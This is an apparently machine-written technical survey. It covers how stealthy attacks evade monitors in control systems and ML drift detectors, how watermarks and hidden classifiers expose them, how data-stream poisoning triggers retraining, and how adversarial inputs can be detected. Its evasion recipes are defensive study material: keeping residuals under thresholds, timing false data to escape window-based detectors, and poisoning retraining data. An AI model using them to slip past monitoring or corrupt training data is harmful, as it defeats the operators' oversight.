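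A CUSUM limits the attacker more. Murguia and Ruths's version adds up the normalized squared innovations, and its allowance b must exceed the number of readings per step. After one larger error at the start, the attacker must keep each squared innovation at or below b. With b = 1.1, the estimate in the cold store rises by about 0.7 degrees an hour, roughly half as fast. The attacker must also know the CUSUM's running total when the attack starts, and the monitor never sends that total over the network.

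In the cold store, the error still grows without limit under both tests because the filter's model lets the temperature wander freely. Murguia and Ruths prove that the error stays bounded if the system tends to return to normal by itself. The long-run bound under the chi-squared test is then √(α/b) times the bound under the CUSUM, where α is the chi-squared threshold and b is the CUSUM's allowance. For two readings per step and false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, they put this ratio at two or more, but their formula gives about 1.5 to 2.1. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, which used a larger allowance, the ratio was 1.28. If the system is unstable, the error can grow without limit under either test.

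A constant push in one direction leaves other traces. In the cold store, every innovation is positive. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) tests the signs of the residuals for such patterns and detects attacks that a CUSUM misses. The lack of false alarms is also suspicious. A 5% test normally raises a false alarm about once in 20 hours, so 100 hours without one would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. An attacker can avoid both traces by imitating real noise more closely, but then has less room to push the estimate.

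### A limit that holds for every test

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, ask how much damage an attacker can do if the monitor may use any test. They use a number ε to measure how well an attack is hidden. If a test must keep its chance of missing the attack below a fixed level, its false-alarm probability can at best fall roughly as e^(−εk) as the number of readings k grows. The smaller ε is, the more readings the monitor needs to be equally confident.

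For a system with one sensor, the most damaging attack with a given ε multiplies the variance of the innovations by v, which is the larger solution of:

v = 1 + 2ε + ln v

The table gives some examples. The numbers of readings are approximate because the theory describes long series.

| ε | Increase in the variance of the innovations | Readings needed for a false-alarm probability of 1% |
|---|---|---|
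| 0.1 | 77% | 46 |
| 0.01 | 21% | 460 |
| 0.001 | 6.5% | 4,600 |

For small attacks, halving the extra variance makes the attack take about four times as long to detect. An attack that no test can detect better than guessing causes no extra error. An attacker who knows the system's equations and the normal control input can't do more damage by knowing more about the system's state.

For this result, Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the control commands and that the system has no zeros of the kind found in the two-room cold store. Under these conditions, an attack hidden in noise can do only limited damage. If the system does have such zeros, an attack hidden in its unstable zero dynamics can do unlimited damage. The calculation depends only on the distribution of the readings, so the monitor would need just as many readings to detect a worn pump that made the innovations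 6.5% more variable in the same way.

### Replayed recordings

In a replay attack, an attacker records a system's sensor readings during normal operation and later sends the recording to the control center while interfering with the system. The attacker doesn't need to know the system's equations, because the recording already has the right noise, correlations and response to past control inputs.

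When the replay begins, the monitor's forecast may not match the recorded readings. In many systems this mismatch soon fades, because the filter corrects its estimate toward the readings it receives. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) measures how much information the readings contain about whether a replay is under way. In its simulation, this information falls to zero over time, so waiting longer does not help a passive monitor.

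### Adding a secret signal

Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, re-examine the best-known defense, which Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed in 2009. The operators add a small random signal, called a watermark, to the control input. Because they know its values, they can calculate its effect on the readings. Replayed readings contain the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one.

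*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) treats the problem as a choice between two explanations, which are that the readings come from the system now or that they come from a recording. If the noise and the watermark are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio test for a single set of readings uses this statistic:

g = (y − m)ᵀW⁻¹(y − m) − yᵀ(W + U)⁻¹y

Here y is the readings' deviation from normal, and m is the deviation that the current watermark should cause. W is the covariance of the readings without a watermark, and U is the covariance that the watermark adds. The first term is large if the readings do not fit the current watermark. The second term allows for how unusual the readings would be in a recording. The monitor raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold that depends on the false-alarm rate the operators accept.

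For example, suppose the temperature in a simpler cold store varies independently each hour with a variance of 1, and the thermometer's noise also has a variance of 1. Every hour, the operators add a random watermark to the cooling power, which changes that hour's temperature by a known amount. During a replay, each reading contains the effect of an old watermark, but the operators subtract the effect of the current one. The difference therefore has a variance of 2 plus twice the variance of the watermark's effect.

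The table shows the calculated results. The second column uses a 5% chi-squared test on the difference between the reading and its expected value. The third gives the time until the average log-likelihood ratio favors a replay by 100 to 1.

| Watermark variance | Chance of an alarm in each hour of a replay | Hours until the evidence is about 100 to 1 | Variance of the real temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
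| 0 | 5% | Never | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 70 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 17% | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 3 | 5 |

Without a watermark, the test raises alarms no more often during a replay than at any other time. Adding a watermark with a variance of 1 lets the test detect most replays within a day or two if the monitor adds up the evidence, but it also keeps the variance of the real temperature at twice its normal level, even if nobody ever attacks.

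Researchers usually measure how much a watermark degrades control with the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) cost, a weighted average of the squared deviations from the desired state and the squared control effort. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* finds that the increase in LQG cost is proportional to the watermark's variance, as is a lower bound on the information that reveals a replay. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) looks for the best tradeoff between LQG cost and detection. Because the exact detection performance is difficult to maximize, it instead maximizes the trace of UW⁻¹, which is the watermark's effect on the readings relative to the noise.

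Other designs try to improve detection without further reducing control performance. In *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues design the watermark and controller together and test the method on a simplified chemical system with three tanks. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) feeds the controller a randomly delayed state estimate instead of adding separate noise. In its example, detection and control performance are comparable to or better than those of an ordinary watermark. These results come from particular simulated systems, so they do not establish a detection rate that operators could expect elsewhere.

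### Why a watermark does not stop every attack

A watermark exposes a replay because the recording replaces the real readings, which carry the watermark's current effect. An attacker who instead adds something to the real readings, or to the system's inputs, can leave that effect intact. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, adding a secret signal doesn't change which attacks are undetectable, because the readings are the sum of the response to the signal and the response to the attack.

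In the two-room cold store, for example, if the operators add a watermark to the heat pump's commands, the front thermometer shows its full effect. The attacker's extra commands still cancel the leaking heat, even if the attacker doesn't know the watermark, so the back room warms as before. The same applies to covert attacks, in which an attacker disturbs the system and uses a model of it to subtract the disturbance's effect from the readings.

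### Secret changes to the system

The operators can also use moving target defense, which means changing the system itself so that an attacker's model of it becomes wrong. The replacement voltage meter in the previous section had this effect by accident.

On a power grid, operators can use devices that change a line's reactance, a property that affects how power divides between lines. Suppose three lines form a loop. In the linear model, the flows f around the loop and the lines' reactances r must satisfy:

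r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + r₃f₃ = 0

If every reactance is 1, an attacker can add 20 units to the first flow reading and subtract 10 from each of the others without breaking this rule. If the operators secretly raise the first line's reactance to 1.2, the false changes, each multiplied by its line's reactance, add up to 4 instead of zero. If each meter has a typical error of one unit, this raises the sum of squared residuals by about 4.7 with no other noise, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. An attack half as large adds only about 1.2 and would probably go unnoticed.

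Some false data stays undetected after any such change. In the previous section's example of a town at the end of a single line, changing that line's reactance would not expose the false readings, because a real increase in the town's power use could produce the same readings at any reactance. The change affects only the voltage angle that the control center infers. The defense needs loops in the grid, or other relations between readings that the change alters.

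Secret changes can also expose attacks on a system's zero dynamics. Eslami and Khorasani describe an earlier proposal that transforms signals with a secret matrix and changes the matrix periodically so that attackers can't work it out. In the two-room cold store, suppose the control center multiplies every pump command by a secret number and the pump divides by the same number. The pump then also divides any attack added in transit. The attack stays just as well hidden if the number never changes, but if it changes during the attack, the attacker's commands no longer match the heat leaking from the back room, and the front thermometer starts to move.

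If the change makes the attacker's commands 20% stronger when the back room is 10 degrees too warm, the front room cools by at most about 0.7 degrees before recovering, which a noisy thermometer might not show clearly. The size and timing of secret changes therefore matter as much as their secrecy.

Eslami and Khorasani propose a different method that works even if the attacker knows every detail of the design. They add an auxiliary system that receives the same commands as the real one but has no zero dynamics, so a command that is invisible in the real system's readings affects the auxiliary system's output. Earlier designs assumed that attackers could not alter this output on its way to the control center. In the new design, the auxiliary system also uses its output to calculate when to send its next message, and the control center checks whether messages arrive at the expected times.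 An attacker who alters the messages may still fail to correct their timing. The method relies on the assumption that the attacker can add signals to messages in transit but can't control when the auxiliary system sends them.

### What an active test needs

An active test needs a secret, which can be a random signal (a watermark) or a parameter. The system's response must depend on the secret strongly enough to stand out from the noise, and the attacker must be unable to compute that response in time. An attacker who knows the system's equations and can read the watermark as it passes through the network can calculate the right response and add it to a recording. If a secret parameter stays the same for months, an attacker has time to estimate it from ordinary readings.

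The test also works only if an attack changes the system's response. A watermark therefore works against a recording but not against the heat-pump attack, which doesn't change the response to the watermark. A thermometer in the back room would solve this problem, but keeping the watermark secret or making it stronger would not.

Active tests can also help distinguish a natural shift from false readings. Suppose the thermometer in the simpler cold store shows a rise of 3 degrees. During a real warm spell, the temperature still responds to the watermark, so each extra degree of expected cooling lowers the reading by about one degree. Readings replayed from an old warm spell would be unrelated to the current watermark. With a watermark variance of 1, the operators could estimate the watermark's effect from 50 hourly readings with a standard error of about 0.2, which is enough to tell a one-degree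 effect from none. The statistic g is less suitable here, because a real warm spell would also raise it.

A missing response can come from a fault as well as an attack. If the cooling unit's control valve is stuck, the watermark never reaches the store. If a software fault makes the control center read yesterday's stored temperatures, the data are identical to those of a replay attack. In both cases the operators learn that the readings do not reflect their current commands, but they have to inspect the valve, the software and the access logs to find out why.

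## Drift detectors for machine learning: changes they miss and false changes they accept

The tests in the previous sections compare readings with what equations predict for a grid, an aircraft or a cold store. Nobody has such equations for a bank's customers, so engineers who monitor machine learning models instead use a reference sample, which is data from a period they trust, often the data they tested the model on. A drift detector compares current data with the reference sample and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

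This substitution means any later change in customers' behavior can raise an alarm, because a reference sample only records how they behaved in one period. Ordinary changes in demand, by contrast, cancel out of a power grid's residual.

### Comparing one feature at a time

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single feature. For every value z, it calculates the share of old data at or below z, written F₁(z), and the same share of new data, F₂(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

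D = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

Suppose 60% of 1,000 reference payments were for $50 or less, but only 52% of today's 1,000 payments are, and the gap is smaller at every other amount. D is then 0.08. With samples this size, chance alone produces a D above 0.061 in 5% of cases, so the test raises an alarm. With 100 payments per sample, the threshold would be 0.19 and the test would miss this change. With a million, it would be 0.002, so a change too small to matter would raise an alarm.

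A fraud classifier may use 50 features. If the bank tested each one at the 5% level, it would get at least one false alarm in most comparisons. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a threshold of 0.087, so the change in payment amounts no longer raises an alarm.

The correction can hide important changes, and a single-feature test can miss them even without it. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. A single-feature detector missed a subtle change in the age column, although the model's false positive rate had risen.

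KS tests also miss changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose half of all payments are small and half are large, and half occur by day and half at night. At first all the small payments occur by day, and later they all occur at night. The relationship between amount and time has reversed, but each feature's distribution is unchanged, so D is zero for both.

### Comparing all features together

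Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole data points instead of separate features. It needs a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two points. A common choice is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the points and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old data) + (average similarity within the new data) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new data)

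If both sets come from the same distribution, an old point and a new point are on average as similar as two old points, and the result is close to zero.

In the example of the reversed payments, let small and day be 0, large and night be 1, and σ be 1. Two old payments are identical half the time (similarity 1) and differ in both features the other half (similarity 0.14), so their average similarity is 0.57. The average for two new payments is the same. An old and a new payment always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is 0.37. The squared MMD is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, so MMD detects the change that both KS tests miss.

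According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), MMD is a true metric if and only if its kernel is "characteristic", as the one above is. MMD is then zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with unlimited data, a test based on it would detect any difference between them.

With limited data, the bank needs a threshold. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the standard way to get one, a permutation test. The bank mixes the old and new payments, divides them at random into two groups, and calculates the MMD between the groups. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the one between the old and new payments, and the bank raises an alarm if this share is below, say, 5%.

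The method assumes that the payments are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Real payments often aren't, because those from the same day share conditions such as the weather or a public holiday. Random mixing spreads these similarities over both groups, so the test can raise an alarm when comparing two ordinary days. Rabanser and colleagues list correlation between neighboring time steps as an open problem for their methods.

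### Detection rates and harmless shifts

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much data such tests need. They altered two well-known image collections in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class. Their best method applied KS tests to the probabilities that an image classifier assigned to each class. The best version of MMD used images compressed by an untrained neural network. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected.

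| New images | KS tests on classifier outputs | MMD on compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not tested |

The MMD tests used at most 1,000 images because the computation MMD requires grows steeply with the amount of data. The KS tests did well partly because they used a classifier that already extracts useful information from images.

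Shifts that affect only some of the data are harder to detect. With 1,000 new images, the KS tests detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images. This matters for security because an attacker often supplies only a small part of a model's data.

Many shifts that a sensitive test detects are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although researchers usually treat the two sets as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open and centered. The difference did not noticeably affect the classifier's accuracy.

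A monitoring team can judge whether a shift is harmful by training a second classifier to tell old data from new. The team then obtains correct labels for the examples that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checks how well the original model does on them. This requires far fewer labels than checking all the new data. A bank could use the same method to decide which payments its investigators should look at first.

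### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Some harmful changes don't show up in any test on the inputs. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, notes that drift can invalidate a classifier's decision boundary without changing the distribution of the observed data. This would happen if gamers replaced an equal number of thieves among the people who make tiny payments at night.

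Learner-based detectors need correct labels because they track a classifier's errors and raise an alarm if they become more frequent. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, calls this the most widely studied and applied approach. These detectors can't register an error until the correct label arrives, and a bank may not learn about a fraudulent payment until the customer sees the monthly statement. They also miss changes that leave the overall error rate the same, for example when a classifier makes fewer errors on one group of customers and more on another.

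### Drift that two windows cannot show

Continuous monitoring also requires choosing which data to compare. Most detectors compare a window of recent data with a reference window, which can be fixed at the start of the stream, grow to include all the data before the current window, or slide along just behind it. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that each choice makes certain changes undetectable, regardless of which test compares the windows.

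Suppose the data at time t are a mixture of two sources, P and Q, and f(t) is the share from P. The distribution at time t is:

D(t) = f(t)P + (1 − f(t))Q

A detector that compares windows has access only to the average distribution in each window. If every possible set of data values has the same average probability in both windows of every pair compared, no two-sample test can tell the windows apart. The theorem also shows that, with unlimited data and a true metric such as MMD, a detector misses a drift only when this condition holds.

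Hinder and colleagues worked out what this means for three common designs that update after every data point.

| Reference window | Drift that it misses |
|---|---|
| Sliding, as long as the current window | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| Fixed | Any pattern that begins after the reference, repeats once per length of the current window and has the same average as the reference |
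| Growing | Any pattern within the initial reference, if the stream then stays constant at the same average |

For example, suppose a stream alternates between 50 points from source A and 50 from source B. Any 100 consecutive points contain 50 from each source, so two sliding windows of 100 points always contain the same mixture, even though the source changes every 50 points. A fixed reference made up of the first 150 points contains 100 from A and 50 from B, so its mixture differs from that of every later window of 100 points.

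They tested the theory on simulated streams of 1,000 points, using a permutation test with MMD and a current window of 100 points. For each stream they recorded the smallest p-value, which should be close to zero if the test detects the drift. The table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range of these p-values over 500 runs.

| Stream | Sliding reference | Fixed reference, 100 points | Fixed reference, 150 points | Growing reference, initially 100 points |
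|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats throughout | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Varies in the first 100 points, then constant | 0.00 | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Varies in the first 150 points, then constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.00 |
| Varies in the first 100 points, then repeats | 0.00 | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Where the p-values are above 0.2, the detectors would raise no alarm at any usual threshold. Across all the streams and designs they tried, Hinder and colleagues found only one case that did not match the theory.

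The p-values are suspiciously high. If a stream never changes, a single comparison gives a p-value below 0.1 in about one run in ten, and the smallest of several p-values is usually lower. Here the p-values stayed above 0.25 in at least nine runs in ten, probably because each source contributes almost exactly the same number of points to every window, whereas random sampling would make those numbers vary. A two-sided test could also raise an alarm when windows are too similar, like the test for unusually small residuals in power grids. An attacker could avoid this by choosing the source of each point at random with the right probability.

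### The likeness to false data in power grids

To construct such streams, Hinder and colleagues write each comparison as a row of a matrix M. For two windows of 100 points, the row contains 1/100 for each point in the first window, −1/100 for each point in the second and zero for all other points. They then look for a list v of shares between 0 and 1, one for each point, that satisfies:

Mv = 0

The corresponding condition for false data a in a power grid is a − HKa = 0, where K is the matrix that turns readings into the estimated state. In both cases, the monitor applies a fixed linear calculation to the data and cannot detect changes in directions for which the result is zero, even if a more sensitive test is applied afterward. Replacing KS tests with MMD lets the bank detect a change in how features relate, but it cannot recover information lost by averaging over the windows.

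The two results differ in what an attacker can gain. A grid attacker with access to enough meters can move the estimate by any amount. In a data stream, the average share from each source has to stay the same, so an attacker can choose when false data arrive but cannot increase their share. A gang that already supplies 2% of a bank's payments could concentrate them in one hour of each day, which might overload the investigators on duty. It could not increase its share to 10% without changing the averages.

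A test that compares two sliding windows can still miss a slow increase. Suppose each window has 1,000 payments, the gang's payments are smaller than all others, and the gang's share of payments rises by 2 percentage points per window. Neighboring windows differ by only 2 points, well below the KS threshold of 6.1. After 20 windows the gang makes 40% of all payments. Comparing each window with a fixed reference would reveal the change after about four windows. But a natural trend of the same speed would raise the same alarm, and if the new behavior lasted, the alarm would continue until someone updated the reference.

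Detectors that wait for a whole batch of data instead of updating after every point have a simpler weakness. Hinder and colleagues note that they can miss any drift within a batch. If the bank compares one day's payments with the previous day's, for example, the order of payments within each day doesn't affect the result.

### Combining detectors and testing within a window

The first of two remedies that Hinder and colleagues describe is to combine detectors, since a drift then goes undetected only if all of them miss it. In the simulations, whenever one design missed the drift in a stream, another detected it clearly. The choice of detectors matters, however. Suppose a pair of 150-point sliding windows is added to a pair of 100-point windows. The new pair would reveal a stream that alternates between sources A and B every 50 points, because one window would contain 100 points from A and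 the next only 50. But both pairs would miss a stream that switches every 25 points, because both window lengths are multiples of its 50-point cycle.

Sliding and growing reference windows work better together. With unlimited data, a stream that escapes detection with the sliding reference must repeat forever, and one that escapes detection with the growing reference must eventually become constant, so only a stream that never changes can escape both. In practice the windows are finite, and both detectors would still measure almost no change in a stream that switches source every few points, though such a stream hardly differs from a constant mixture. Running two detectors also produces more false alarms unless the operators raise both thresholds.

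The second remedy is to look for drift within a single window, for example by testing whether a point's position in the window helps to predict its value. In a window with 50 points from A followed by 50 from B, the position does help. Hinder and colleagues state that these detectors are not vulnerable to attacks that exploit the choice of windows. The detectors still need enough data to separate a real pattern from noise.

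### Making a detector ignore expected changes

The same theory can also help reduce false alarms. Engineers can choose windows so that a detector misses only the harmless changes they expect. Hinder and colleagues tried this on a water distribution network, where both leaks and changes in demand affect the pressure readings. Demand falls at night and follows a different pattern on weekends.

The detector used MMD to compare two consecutive sliding windows and searched the results for the shape that a sudden change produces. One-day windows canceled out the cycle of day and night, but the detector still flagged weekends because Saturdays differed from Fridays. One-week windows each contained exactly one weekend wherever they began, and the detector mainly flagged the leak. The researchers also tried windows of six and a half days to check that the result did not come from an instability in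 the method. The study tested the detector on one network and does not report rates of false alarms or missed leaks.

A detector that ignores weekly patterns will ignore them whatever their cause. Suppose someone has illegally taken the same amount of water every Saturday since before the monitoring began. Each one-week window contains one theft, so the thefts affect the current and reference averages equally and the detector misses them. If the thefts begin later, the first one changes only the current average, and the detector may raise an alarm. Once both windows contain a theft, that difference disappears, so operators who dismiss the first alarm as an unusual weekend may not get another.

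More generally, an attacker may be able to imitate whatever a detector is built to ignore. Suppose the bank knows that foreign purchases rise in December, so it allows them to double before it raises an alarm. If honest purchases rise by only half, thieves can add fraudulent ones equal to half the usual number without raising the alarm. A stricter limit would allow less fraud but cause more false alarms in a busy year. To reduce both, the bank needs information that thieves cannot easily fake, such as whether the customer's phone is in the country where the purchase takes place.

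### Retraining on false data

A false alarm can change the model itself if alarms trigger retraining. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a common arrangement with two levels of alarm. At the first, a warning, the system starts storing recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. At the second, it replaces the old classifier with the new one. An attacker who can trigger both alarms can therefore supply much of the data that the new classifier learns from.

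In 2020, Korycki and Krawczyk proposed what they called the first taxonomy of poisoning attacks on data streams. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts individual false examples, such as legitimate payments reported as fraud. These do not cause a false drift alarm, but they can slow or exaggerate the model's adaptation to a real change. An outlier filter may catch them if there are only a few.

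In concept-based poisoning, the false examples form a coherent group that looks like a real new pattern. For example, a gang might use accounts it controls to make thousands of similar late-night gift card purchases and never report them as fraud. An outlier filter misses these because they resemble each other. They can cause a false alarm, and if they arrive during a real change, they can pull the model in the opposite direction. Both kinds of poisoning can also waste the time of experts who label uncertain cases.

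Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector to resist these attacks. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input. The detector averages the difference between the input and the reconstruction over batches of 25 to 100 examples and calculates the trend in that average. It raises an alarm if the trend up to one batch doesn't help to forecast the trend up to the next.

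Two additions protect the network while it learns. One reduces the influence of extreme examples on each update. The other models noise so that the network can ignore input features that appear corrupted.

They tested the detector on 12 data streams, half artificial and half from real sources such as network security and physics. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the examples wrong labels. In another they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. They compared their detector with five existing ones, using the same type of decision tree as the classifier for all six.

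The classifier's accuracy was acceptable with every detector when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong. When more were wrong, its accuracy often approached that of random guessing with the existing detectors, but it never fell sharply with the new one, even at 25%. The false concepts did more damage, eventually pushing accuracy below that of random guessing with every existing detector, though it remained high with the new one.

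These accuracy results are better evidence than the Relative Loss of Robustness, a summary measure that Korycki and Krawczyk introduce. Its formula gives a higher value for a greater loss, but they treat higher values as better.

The experiments do not show whether the detector can recognize false drift that closely resembles real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that a real change becomes steadily more common in the stream, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the data. Their experiments fit this assumption, since even 100 false concepts add up to only 25,000 examples in streams of at least a million. A patient attacker could supply a false pattern that grows steadily, as a real one does. Conversely, a real change that begins suddenly among a few customers may at first look like an attack. The experiments also did not include attacks adapted to the new detector.

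### Monitoring the classifier's uncertain cases

Earlier research tried to avoid unnecessary retraining by ignoring changes that do not affect the classifier's decisions. In 2017, Sethi and Kantardzic proposed monitoring the margin, the region where a classifier is uncertain. Suppose a fraud classifier gives each payment a score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. The bank could track the share of payments that score between 0.4 and 0.6. If that share rises from 5% to 15%, customers or thieves are probably doing something the classifier did not learn about. This method needs no labels, and it ignores changes such as an increase in ordinary grocery purchases.

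In a 2018 paper, Sethi and Kantardzic showed that attackers can defeat this method. An attacker who has sent enough test inputs can learn which ones the classifier accepts with confidence and use only those, so the attack succeeds without adding to the uncertain cases.

Their solution divides the input features between two classifiers. The first makes the decisions, and the second stays hidden. For example, the first might use the amount and the type of shop, and the second the time of day and the device. A thief can send test payments to learn which amounts and shops the bank accepts, but the answers contain no information about the other features. Stolen payments will therefore often pass the first classifier but not the second, and the monitor raises an alarm if the two disagree more than usual. Like the secret signals in the previous section, the hidden classifier requires the attacker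 to match something that the system's responses do not reveal.

After an alarm, an expert labels a batch of new inputs, and the system retrains both classifiers only if accuracy has fallen. This keeps it from retraining just because an attacker has made the classifiers disagree. The table gives average accuracy in experiments with one simulated attack, using a version of the system that redistributes features between the classifiers when it retrains them.

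| Data | No monitoring | Margin | Hidden classifier | Labels for every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74% | 74% | 94% | 96% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74% | 74% | 97% | 98% |
| Phishing websites | 69% | 69% | 91% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 72% | 72% | 93% | 96% |

The margin method did not detect any of the four attacks, so it was no better than no monitor. The hidden classifier gave almost the same accuracy as labeling every input but needed labels for only 2.5% of them. Redistributing the features made retraining more effective, but it also moved some hidden features into the classifier that attackers can test. Keeping the original division instead lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

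In these experiments only the malicious data changed, because Sethi and Kantardzic assumed that legitimate data do not drift. The results therefore do not show that disagreement distinguishes attacks from natural shift. For example, when tickets for a large concert go on sale, the first classifier may flag the amounts as fraudulent while the second classifies the times and devices as normal. Disagreement would then rise without any attack, and the bank would need the expert's labels to find out why.

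### Drift detection for malware

More recent work has applied drift detection to malware, where both malicious and harmless software change constantly. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, grouped samples by time and used changes in how they cluster to decide when to retrain a classifier. The classifier was far more accurate than one that was never retrained, and its accuracy was generally within 1% of that of one retrained at regular intervals, with much less computation. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) extends the comparison to other detectors, including MMD. It describes abrupt drift as the easiest kind to detect and gradual or recurring drift as harder, which gives a patient attacker an advantage.

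Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks that fool a malware classifier do not always fool the drift detector used with it.

A drift detector can provide some protection even if nobody designed it for security, but this depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst inspects the unusual files, the attacker has to evade both the classifier and the detector. If the system automatically adds those files to its training data, an attacker may want to trigger an alarm. Retraining on a fixed schedule does not solve this, because the attacker can supply false data before the next retraining. In either case, operators need to check where new data came from and whether its labels are right before training the model on it.

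## Statistical tests that separate adversarial inputs from natural shift

Drift detectors respond to any large enough change, so it is hard to tell from an alarm what caused it. Some researchers have looked for traits that appear in manipulated inputs but not in naturally shifted ones. Most of this work is on one kind of adversarial example, an ordinary image that an algorithm has altered until a classifier gets it wrong. A common algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), makes many small changes that each increase the classifier's error, while keeping every pixel value within a set distance of the original. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of four steps is written 4/255.

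### Early claims and their failure

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ statistically from a classifier's training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. They tested this on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical records, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel measure from the previous section. A sample of 50 attacked inputs was usually enough for the test to raise an alarm in all 200 trials. The main exception was an attack that changed about one pixel per digit, which the test could not reliably detect even with 500 inputs.

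Those trials compared attacked data with ordinary data. Grosse and colleagues also measured how far some harmless edits moved the digits, and those results were less encouraging.

| Digits compared with the training data | MMD |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.11 |
| Attack that changes about 20 pixels | 0.14 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 0.52 |
| Strongest attack along the classifier's gradient | 0.60 |
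| Mirrored | 0.31 |
| Blurred | 1.02 |
| Subsampled | 2.16 |

Blurring and subsampling moved the digits further than any of the attacks did. A threshold high enough to let blurred digits pass would therefore let all the attacks pass too. The test could show that attacked digits were unusual, but not whether an attack or a natural change had made them so.

Later in 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reported that ten detection methods, including the MMD test, failed against stronger attacks or attackers who knew about them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced the MMD test's failure to how researchers had used it. They replaced the standard kernel with one based on a neural network and tuned to make the test as sensitive as possible, and they set the threshold by a method that allows for dependence between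 attacked inputs. With these changes, the test could again tell attacked images from natural ones.

### Measuring spread and instability

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that MMD measures the wrong property. MMD mainly responds to shifts in the data's average position, but attacks may barely move that average and instead change how the data are arranged around it. The paper's method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, compares a batch of new images with a trusted reference set in four steps.

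The first step is to run every image through the classifier and record its features, usually the values in the second-to-last layer. These values summarize the image just before the classifier chooses a class.

The second step measures how widely the features are spread. For each set of images, the method calculates:

V = (average similarity of an image to itself) − (average similarity between different images)

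The variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference between the two sets' values of V. With the usual kernel, an image's similarity to itself is 1. If the average similarity between different images is 0.60 in the reference set and 0.75 in the new batch, the values of V are 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and VD is 0.15² = 0.0225. Optimized inputs should change VD because an attack tends to push features away from where the features of ordinary images lie. The features may end up more scattered or more tightly clustered, and VD responds to both because the difference is squared.

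The third step measures instability. The method makes 200 copies of each image, adds different random noise to each copy, and records the features again. It then calculates a covariance matrix for the image, which shows how much each feature varies across the copies and which features vary together. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of to the images. An attack limited to small changes typically moves an image just across the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the classifier's response. Ordinary images tend to lie further from a boundary, so noise affects the response less.

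The fourth step combines the two statistics and sets the threshold. With t as the pair (VD, PCD) and S as the covariance matrix of these two statistics in trusted data, the combined score is:

T = tᵀS⁻¹t

If VD is three times its standard deviation in trusted data, PCD is four times its own, and the two are uncorrelated, the score is 9 + 16 = 25. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 17, because part of the evidence would be redundant. A permutation test, like the one for drift detectors, sets a threshold that at most 5% of trusted batches should exceed.

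Zhou and colleagues checked the reasoning on artificial two-dimensional points. Spreading the points more widely raised VD from 0.004 to 0.22 and left PCD at zero. Moving them closer to the class boundary raised PCD from zero to 1.6 and left VD at about 0.003. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the combined test detected every batch of ten images altered by PGD at 4/255, while the method of Gao and colleagues detected 29%.

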